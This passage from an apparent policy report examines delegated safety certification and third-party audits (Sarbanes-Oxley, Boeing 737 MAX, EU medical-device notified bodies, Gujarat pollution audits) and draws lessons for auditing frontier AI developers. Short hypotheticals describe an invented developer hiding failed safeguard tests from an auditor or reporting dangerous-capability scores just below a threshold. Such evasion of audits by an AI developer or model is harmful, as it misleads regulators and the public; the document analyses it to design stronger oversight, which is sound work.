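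A fixed threshold gave companies a reason to stay below it. If a company has a float of $73 million and its share price rises by 5 percent, its float becomes $76.7 million and it must pay for the additional audit work. It can get back under the threshold if its founder buys $2 million of shares from outsiders, or if it pays out cash that it would otherwise have spent on a new factory.

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), by Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman, examines whether companies behaved this way. Compared with larger companies, those with an incentive to stay under the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to hold down a share price. The exemption saved these companies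 money but discouraged some of them from growing.

Peter Iliev used the same threshold to measure the effect of the rule itself in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Companies with floats just above and just below $75 million should be similar, except that only those above it had to comply from 2004. He found that some companies had held down their float to avoid the rule. To keep this from distorting the comparison, he used floats from 2002, before the rule took effect, to predict which companies would have to comply.

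Compliance made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress intended. But it raised audit fees considerably, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. This supports exempting them, at least from the rule in its early and most expensive form. However, investors might have undervalued some of the benefits, since share prices don't reflect the frauds that compliance prevented.

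Later evidence is less favourable to the exemption. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017) that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Some of these companies had weak controls that they failed to disclose, which reduced their operating performance by an estimated $719 million. Part of the loss fell on investors who bought shares without knowing about the weaknesses.

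Heavy duties can also reduce the supply of auditors. The number of firms registered with the PCAOB fell by about 21 percent between 2021 and 2025. An opinion piece, Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Proposal Would Preserve Quality and Ease Burdens* (2026), attributes the decline partly to the cost and risk of auditing listed companies. Some of the firms that left may have been bad, but their clients had fewer auditors to choose from.

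Frontier developers should be less tempted to stay small to avoid an audit. If a compliance audit took 15 person-months at $30,000 a month, it would cost $450,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million. Few companies would turn away customers to save that amount. A developer with something to hide might, because it would also avoid the auditor's findings.

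## Delegated certification of aircraft and medical devices

The United States lets an aircraft manufacturer's own employees do much of the government's safety certification, whereas the firms that audit American companies' accounts are separate businesses from their clients. For medical devices such as pacemakers and hip implants, the EU relies on outside certifiers, called "notified bodies", which the manufacturer chooses and pays.

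Both systems have failed badly. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants that the French company PIP had filled with silicone not approved for medical use.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design before airlines can use it in the United States. It has delegated part of this work to industry for more than 50 years, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains. At first the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturer, and gave each a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that let a whole company act on its behalf. Boeing then selected, paid and supervised about 1,500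 "authorised representatives", who checked its designs for the FAA.

One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the older representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought the new system had removed that check. Boeing managers now also stood between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, so the agency had far fewer questions to answer but also heard about fewer problems.

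In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and some of its language is harsh. But it relies heavily on Boeing's own records, and two other inquiries support many of its findings, one by the Transportation Department's inspector general and one by a team of aviation authorities from several countries.

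### How the flight-control software passed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A similar fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 less than five months later.

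Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing "speed trim" system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan.

In its reply to the House committee, Boeing said it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the software from regulators, but found that the company concealed it from pilots. According to the international team, the information reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, so anyone there would have had difficulty seeing what the software could do.

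MCAS also became more powerful during certification. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, two Boeing managers approved a redesign that let it act at lower speeds. Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

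The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve the most relevant safety documents. In April 2015 it reserved the right to approve the safety analysis of the stabiliser. Boeing submitted a new version in November 2016, and the next month the FAA accepted it and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second analysis, which covered the flight computer, because it needed corrections, but at the same time it let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

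The share of certification tasks the FAA had delegated rose from 32 percent (28 of 87) in 2013 to 87 percent (79 of 91) by November 2016. The agency was handing over more of the work when it most needed to find out what had changed since the early briefings.

FAA staff wrote 88 "issue papers" about features of the MAX that needed special attention, but none was specifically about MCAS. The international team believed the agency would probably have required one if its engineers had understood the software. It also thought such a paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

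### What the representatives did not pass on

The House committee documented four cases in which representatives knew something important and either did not tell the FAA or left no evidence that they had.

| Period | What representatives knew | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Colleagues planned to present MCAS as an addition to speed trim | Adopted the plan |
| 2015 to 2018 | A test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Recorded the result in internal documents |
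| 2016 | A test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft when MCAS activated repeatedly | Found no breach of requirements and made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Kept delivering the aircraft |

The most serious result came from a simulator test in which the pilot called the situation "catastrophic", while federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. But no rule required Boeing or its representatives to report the test.

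Both Boeing and the FAA suggested after the crashes that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee persuasively treats this as evidence that the rules were flawed. A frontier developer could use the same defence. If Larkspur, the invented developer, discovered in an unplanned experiment that its safeguards fail under pressure, it could comply with its safety framework without telling its auditor about the experiment. A law can reduce this risk by requiring developers to disclose any result that contradicts the assumptions behind their safety cases, including results from tests that their frameworks don't require.

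### Sixty representatives for every engineer

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, so each engineer oversaw about 60 Boeing representatives. The international team reported that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and that some of them were new engineers with limited certification experience.

In 2015 the inspector general had already found that the FAA lacked an adequate method for deciding how many people this oversight needed. The FAA's inspectors often reported minor problems, such as paperwork errors, and missed those that could affect critical systems. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in oversight by 60 percent. They thought audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

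More engineers would have helped only if their managers listened to them. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling the agency's specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and the Boeing 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. 71 percent of all respondents said their immediate manager supported safety, which suggests that they blamed people higher up.

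Penalties gave Boeing little reason to worry. Under a 2015 settlement over earlier failings, the FAA could demand up to $24 million more if Boeing broke its promises. The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that Boeing had broken some of them and that the agency had not used this power. The full $24 million would have equalled about two hours of Boeing's 2018 revenue of $101 billion.

The faulty alert shows how delegation can also weaken a clear rule. The FAA's acting chief confirmed that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design, even though safety regulations did not require it. But the House Transportation Committee Democrats' *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* reports that one of Boeing's authorised representatives had agreed to delay the repair. Boeing could therefore cite the consent of its own employee, who was acting for the regulator.

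### Why foreign regulators missed it too

Aviation authorities rarely repeat one another's work in full. The authority in the manufacturer's home country does most of the certification, and others validate the result, concentrating on selected features. This saves engineers' time and lets an aircraft enter service in many countries at once, but it also spreads the home authority's mistakes to those countries.

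The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also reviewed the MAX, but its review offered less protection than it might have. Boeing employees had agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS to EASA in the same way as to the FAA, so both regulators received the same incomplete description and were likely to miss the same problem.

Other authorities stopped relying on the FAA after the second crash. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States grounded it on 13 March 2019. EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself and flew its own tests. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and allowed pilots to silence a vibrating warning that could distract them if a sensor failed. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

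Independent reviews kept aircraft grounded longer and used up the authorities' scarce engineering time. But they also led to a safety improvement that the FAA had not required.

### Reform and the missing bolts

FAA chief Stephen Dickson denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve, according to Good Morning America. Congress thought it needed substantial changes. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It gave the FAA a say in who could become a representative and penalised supervisors who interfered with the representatives' work. It also required the agency to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical features.

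These changes address the main failures in the MAX case. But a whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee describes continuing conflicts of interest across the industry. An engineer at General Electric was responsible both for testing engines on the FAA's behalf and for preparing the same engines to pass. The FAA office that supervised Boeing was still investigating undue pressure on representatives at the company.

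On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair, left no record of removing it, and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place.

This time the design was sound and the manufacturing was at fault. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, separate from the approval of the design. The FAA had been issuing these certificates for the MAX itself since 2019, so the failure happened despite government sign-off. By the final inspection, wall panels hid where the bolts were missing. To catch the error, an inspector would have had to be in the factory during the repair or notice that a record was missing.

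After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. Fortune (2025) reported that the FAA allowed an increase in October 2025 and said its oversight would stay the same. A production limit costs a manufacturer sales every month until the regulator is satisfied, so it is probably a stronger incentive than a single fine.

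The FAA gradually restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue all of them again because inspectors had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's (FAA, 2026). The agency had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

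Alternating weeks was a sensible trial, like the rotation of state and federal bank examiners. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so it had a strong reason to be careful in its own weeks. The trial also concerned finished aircraft, so it offers no evidence on whether Boeing's representatives would now report a dangerous new design feature. The FAA says that returning the certificates to Boeing lets FAA inspectors look for problems earlier in production, when an inspector might have noticed the missing bolts.

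### A certificate that is valid in every member state

The EU has no central agency that approves medical devices. Each member state can designate notified bodies, most of them private companies, to assess devices that carry more than a low risk. A manufacturer may hire a notified body in any member state, and that body's certificate allows the manufacturer to sell the device throughout the EU.

A notified body is more independent than a Boeing representative because it doesn't work for the manufacturer, but it does compete for the manufacturer's business. If a German body asks for another year of clinical evidence, the company can look for a more lenient body in another country. The country that designated the lenient body gains the jobs and fees, while most of the patients live elsewhere.

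Having many certifiers makes this worse. Suppose each body has a 2 percent chance of being badly run. With 80 bodies, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one is badly run, and a manufacturer with a poor device needs to find only one. With 36 bodies, the chance falls to 52 percent.

Reporters from The Daily Telegraph and the BMJ, a medical journal, tested the system in 2012 by posing as the makers of a hip implant with design features known to be dangerous. They found notified bodies willing to approve it. The test did not measure how common such bodies were, but a manufacturer needed approval from only one.

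### The breast-implant fraud

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its application. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's design documents and quality system.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the related records before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors never tested a finished implant or examined the company's business records, where purchases of medical gel would have looked too small for the number of implants sold.

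In 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory and found serious manufacturing faults. The inspectors were examining the company's saline implants, so they did not discover the fraud in its silicone ones. But the agency's warning letter was public and would have given a European certifier good reason to inspect the factory without notice.

French officials discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. By then an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

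PIP did deceive TÜV Rheinland, as the certifier has always maintained, but an outside check exists partly to catch deception. PIP could plan around an inspector who came on a known date and looked only at what the company provided. Larkspur could also prepare for an announced audit by hiding the results of failed tests, and the auditor would need server logs or computing bills to notice that some tests were missing.

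### What a certifier owes to patients

Because PIP had gone bankrupt, many women sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, asked for €40,000. She argued that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to do whatever was necessary to meet its obligations. Under the ruling, whether a certifier that failed in this duty must compensate patients depends on national law.

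This gave certifiers a reason to investigate warning signs, but also an incentive not to look for any. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. In 2020, in a health insurer's suit to recover the cost of its members' operations, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

A court in Toulon, France, held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and awarded the women provisional payments of €3,000 each, but an appeal court reversed this in 2015. France's highest civil court then overturned the appeal judgment, and in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud was discovered, the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent.

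The potential damages also far exceed what a certifier could earn from one manufacturer. Compensating 300,000 women at €3,000 each would cost €900 million. Unlimited liability might drive careful certifiers out of the market. A cap on damages would help, as it would for auditors under the FRONTIER Act, and compulsory insurance would ensure that patients were paid up to the cap. Insurers would also have a reason to charge careless certifiers more, although they could struggle to price the risk of a rare disaster.

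### Surprise visits and fewer certifiers

The EU began tightening the system in 2013 and adopted a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017. A member state still designates a notified body, but experts from the European Commission and other member states now help assess it. Other member states can therefore object to a weak body before it starts issuing certificates that they must accept.

Notified bodies must also visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and test samples of their products, so a company running a fraud for a decade would no longer know the date of every inspection in advance. The lead auditor must change after three years, although the manufacturer may keep the same notified body.

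Roughly 80 notified bodies assessed medical devices in the early 2010s. By January 2023, only 36 had a designation under the new regulation. Stricter assessments removed some weak bodies, but Brexit also removed British ones, and others were still waiting for a decision. The remaining bodies had to examine new devices and reassess thousands already on the market.

The European Commission published the resulting backlog when it proposed new deadlines in 2023.

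| Notified bodies' workload | Number |
|---|---|
| Certificates issued under the old rules | 22,793 |
| Of these, due to expire from January to May 2024 | 17,095 |
| Applications under the new regulation by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| Certificates issued under the new regulation by October 2022 | 1,990 |

Even if the bodies issued all 1,990 certificates in the 17 months after the regulation took effect in May 2021, they averaged only 117 a month. At that rate, the other 6,130 applications would have taken more than four years to process, but most of the old certificates were due to expire within 20 months. Hospitals could have lost access to safe devices because the bodies had not reassessed them in time.

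The EU had already delayed the regulation by a year because of the pandemic. Citeline's *European Commission Proposal To Extend MDR Deadlines As Far As 2027* reports that all parties considered further delays urgent. Under the 2023 extension, manufacturers that had applied in time could keep selling higher-risk devices until the end of 2027 and other devices until the end of 2028. The shortage of certifiers weakened the reform by keeping devices approved under the old rules on sale for years longer than planned.

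### The Commission's attempt to reduce the workload

A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* reports that repeated extensions did not solve the system's problems. The European Parliament asked for changes in October 2024, and the Commission held a consultation in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the Parliament's research service, summarises an official evaluation that found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices.

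The Commission proposed a revision on 16 December 2025. Certificates now last at most five years, but under the proposal most would no longer expire, according to a UK government memorandum. A notified body could still set a time limit if it had good reasons. Notified bodies would also continue to carry out periodic reviews and audits based on risk. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* adds that the proposal would accept more kinds of clinical data and regulate well-established technologies more lightly.

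If device certificates no longer expired, certifiers could spend more time on new or dangerous devices. But manufacturers would no longer have to justify their products again at renewal, and certifiers who review devices by risk would have to recognise which ones had become risky. Documents alone may not reveal this, as PIP's breast implants looked ordinary on paper. Ending routine renewals therefore seems safer if surprise visits and product tests remain frequent.

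The Commission had also drafted separate rules on how notified bodies should carry out assessments. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons expected their adoption by that summer (*EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would also have changed the AI Act so that its requirements for high-risk systems no longer applied directly to medical devices containing AI. Gleiss Lutz reports that the Parliament and the Council rejected this change in May 2026 and agreed to keep the devices fully under the Act. Some notified bodies will therefore have to assess software against the AI Act on top of their existing work, and will need people who understand both medicine and machine learning.

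### Which work a state can safely delegate

Delegation persists because the alternatives are expensive and slow. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than most officials will. If Boeing's 1,500 representatives each spent a quarter of their time on certification, the FAA would need 375 full-time engineers to replace them, compared with the 24 who were supervising Boeing. Agencies would have to hire many of these engineers from the companies they regulate.

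American aviation also became very safe while the FAA was delegating much of its work. The House committee cites a single passenger death on US airlines from 2010 to 2018, and the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers fell 95 percent over 20 years. An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Department reviewed the system after the MAX crashes and judged it effective overall. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect safety, so delegation can't explain the whole record, but such a record would be unlikely if the system had routinely approved dangerous aircraft.

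Delegation works best when the task is familiar and the regulator would recognise a wrong answer. The FAA's programme was meant for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that officials could concentrate on new or critical ones. With the MAX, the agency delegated the safety analysis of new software before it understood what the software did. A company's own description is a poor basis for deciding whether its product is new, because the company saves time and money if the regulator decides it isn't.

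The regulator also needs sources of information that the company doesn't control. Boeing's representatives reported through Boeing's managers, and PIP chose what its visitors saw. Direct contact with the representatives, surprise visits and access to purchase records could have helped. Representatives would be freer to talk to the regulator if only the regulator could dismiss them, though the company could still slow their careers.

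Finally, when a certifier performs badly, the state has to be able to take the work back or manage without that certifier. The FAA could sign airworthiness certificates itself for nearly seven years, but it did not have enough engineers to take over the design work. The EU removed weak certifiers, then had to keep the certificates they had issued valid because it lacked replacements.

For frontier AI, a government could probably delegate checks of signatures, security controls and incident records fairly soon, since a second auditor could repeat them cheaply. Tests of a new model's dangerous abilities are harder to delegate safely because evaluators are still developing the methods and each new model may do something its predecessor could not. A regulator that left all these tests to the developer's staff or an auditor chosen by the developer would need enough engineers of its own to repeat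 at least the most important ones.

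## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

Employers in New York hire their own bias auditors, and makers of medical devices choose their own certifiers. Critics blame this for lenient checks, but nobody tested either system with a different way of hiring auditors. Economists ran such a test in Gujarat, a state in western India. They took the choice of auditor away from about half of a group of factories and let the rest hire their own.

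The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were not working and ordered highly polluting plants to commission a private audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to both the plant and the board.

On paper, these rules were stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements. The board considered the reports useless and barely reviewed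 them. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them.

### Too many readings just below the limit

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how unreliable the audits were. They had engineering colleges make unannounced visits to the same plants and repeat the auditors' measurements at the same points. Dust from boiler chimneys has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants at 75 to 100 percent of that limit and only 7 percent above it. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

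The colleges' readings did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' did. Without this comparison, the bunching would not have proved that auditors were lying. Plants might have aimed just below the limit to spend as little as possible on filters, or a regulator friendly to industry might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too.

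The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. Auditors who only wanted to flatter clients would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many had probably not measured at all and had written down a number low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

A regulator could look for similar bunching in AI safety tests. Larkspur, the invented developer, might have to add safeguards when a model scores above 80 percent. If its last three models scored 77, 79 and 78, the regulator would have good reason to repeat the tests.

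### The same auditors, paid differently

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly chose each plant's auditor and paid every auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool. The colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

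In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. The dust readings show that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

| Share of dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Old system | New system |
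|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Engineering colleges | 19% | 14% |

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when it worked under the new system. The difference therefore can't be explained just by the new system attracting more honest auditors. These firms knew how to file an honest report and did so more often when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

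### Less pollution, but little more compliance

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. To isolate the effect of the audits, they left out plants that were receiving extra government inspections in a separate experiment. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of public policies, gives the reduction as 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

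One of the water tests measures how much oxygen microbes use up in the wastewater, and the limit is 30 milligrams per litre. Plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would lower the average by about 43, to 148, which is a lot less pollution but still almost five times the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

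The improvement came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The change in air pollution could be due to chance. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the plants had a record of violations and their other samples were bad too.

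The board's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. An honest audit therefore exposed the worst polluters to a high risk of severe penalties and made little difference to the others.

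Assigning Larkspur an honest auditor would likewise have less effect in Illinois, where the fines are small.

The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided audits. Under both systems, about three in ten plants filed no report, although the board could have closed them for it. The researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that avoided audits. Changing who pays the auditor would not have helped much in New York either, where most employers never published an audit.

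### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test the parts separately and get meaningful results.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonuses and the repeat measurements. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. The bonuses are the most likely cause, but the researchers also reassigned auditors then, so some of the jump may have come from new auditors looking at plants for the first time. The evidence for repeat measurements is tentative. After the colleges unexpectedly checked an auditor's work at a plant under the old system, that auditor reported more accurately at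 other plants under that system.

Higher pay was probably not enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor about $520 more per plant, but the new fee was only about $420 higher. Without repeat measurements, a rational auditor would have pocketed the extra money and kept inventing readings. Repeat measurements alone would also have been weak, because a plant could still have hired an auditor known to be lenient. If the researchers had assigned auditors randomly but left the price at $480, the auditors could not have afforded to do the work.

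The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

In 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random across the state. Its software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. The plant pays a fixed price. J-PAL does not report whether audits stayed as accurate at that scale.

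### Twice the inspections, almost the same compliance

The same economists also tested government inspections. According to J-PAL's summary of the design, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 of 960 plants received extra visits from the board's own engineers and scientists. Each of these plants was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. The extra visits were random, so officials could not choose which plants received them.

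Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that inspections more than doubled but compliance rose only slightly. They suspect the inspections were poorly targeted. The board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a random visit to a moderately polluting plant was unlikely to lead to a severe penalty.

They then built a model of how the board chose its usual inspections. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model, inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The board's choices were still far from ideal, because it had poor information about which plants polluted most.

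American studies offer qualified support for this. *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants cut their air emissions by 15 percent on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. Those inspections may have been better targeted than the random ones in Gujarat, but the two countries also differ in their penalties and in the cost of reducing pollution. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference abstract with preliminary figures on workplace safety, estimates that federal inspectors could prevent 66 percent more injuries at the sites they visit, at no extra cost, by going where a statistical model predicts the largest benefit.

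The audit experiment assigned auditors by lottery, so plants could no longer protect themselves by choosing their own. The inspection experiment also used a lottery, but it took away the board's choice of which plants to inspect most closely, and the board had been choosing fairly well. A law on AI audits should therefore stop developers from choosing their auditors, but it need not stop regulators from deciding whom to examine most closely.

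### A lottery with three tickets

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were enough auditors. Forty-two audit firms were active in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. But few organisations can audit a frontier developer. Suppose six can, but two have recently advised Larkspur and one has no biologists. A lottery among the other three would offer little protection, since Larkspur could hint to all three about future consulting work.

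A frontier auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where learning about a client is expensive, as it is in financial auditing. They add that auditors may care more about their reputation in a market with few firms, though American experience suggests that reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

Repeat measurement is the harder part to copy in AI audits. Two laboratories that sample the same outlet should get similar readings, so the researchers could base a bonus on the difference between them. Some parts of an AI audit can be repeated in the same way. A second evaluator can run the same 200 questions on the same version of Larkspur's model, with the same settings, and should get nearly the same score. It can also check whether a test record exists or whether a former employee's password still works on the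 server that holds the model weights.

Careful assessors can disagree about adequacy, so a bonus for agreement would reward them for guessing what the other would write. The bonus should therefore depend only on facts that a second evaluator can check. The regulator could have an expert panel review the reasoning behind judgements of adequacy, without penalising assessors for unusual conclusions.

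### A levy, with the regulator choosing

In a workable version for frontier AI, the regulator would choose the auditor instead of assigning one by lottery. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that a regulator should choose AI auditors or pay them from a central fund, because developers' confidentiality agreements and the competition for their business can compromise auditors. A law could require the regulator to do both.

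Developers would pay a levy in proportion to their spending on AI. If each of twelve developers needed a compliance audit costing $450,000, the audits would cost $5.4 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1.1 million, bringing the average to about $540,000 per developer. The regulator would set each auditor's fee in advance, based on the work involved, and pay it whatever the auditor found.

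The regulator would appoint an auditor for perhaps three years. Larkspur could object to the choice but not veto it, as with the European Commission's experts. Larkspur could not hire the auditor for other work during the appointment or for some time afterwards. Without that ban, it could still reward leniency, a weakness that *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) identifies in publicly appointed auditors.

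Because experts are scarce, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors depart from the usual conflict-of-interest safeguards if they justify the departures and disclose them prominently. For example, an expert who left Larkspur eight months ago might help design a test but not grade the result.

A regulator that chooses the auditor could appoint a lenient one under political pressure, which Gujarat's software was designed to prevent. Publishing the reasons for each appointment would help, and the regulator could still draw lots whenever several auditors were equally suitable. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* also warns that public appointment adds bureaucracy, which could delay audits and reduce the number of auditors available. Private auditors may get less access than officials would, and some may need security clearances. The law could address the first of these problems by giving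 appointed auditors the same right of access as the regulator.

The regulator should choose most of the repeat tests by risk, for example by rechecking whether a new model can help with biological weapons. It should choose a few at random, because its information may be as poor as the board's was in Gujarat, and because auditors would otherwise learn which answers nobody checks. An auditor that repeatedly reported false results would get no further appointments.

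A dozen developers are too few for an experiment on whether this system makes models safer, but a regulator could test whether it makes auditors report more honestly. If Larkspur also hired its own evaluator, the regulator could compare that evaluator's results with those of the auditor paid from the levy, on the same model and questions. If developers' evaluators kept reporting lower scores for dangerous abilities than the auditors paid from the levy, the regulator would have good reason to distrust them.
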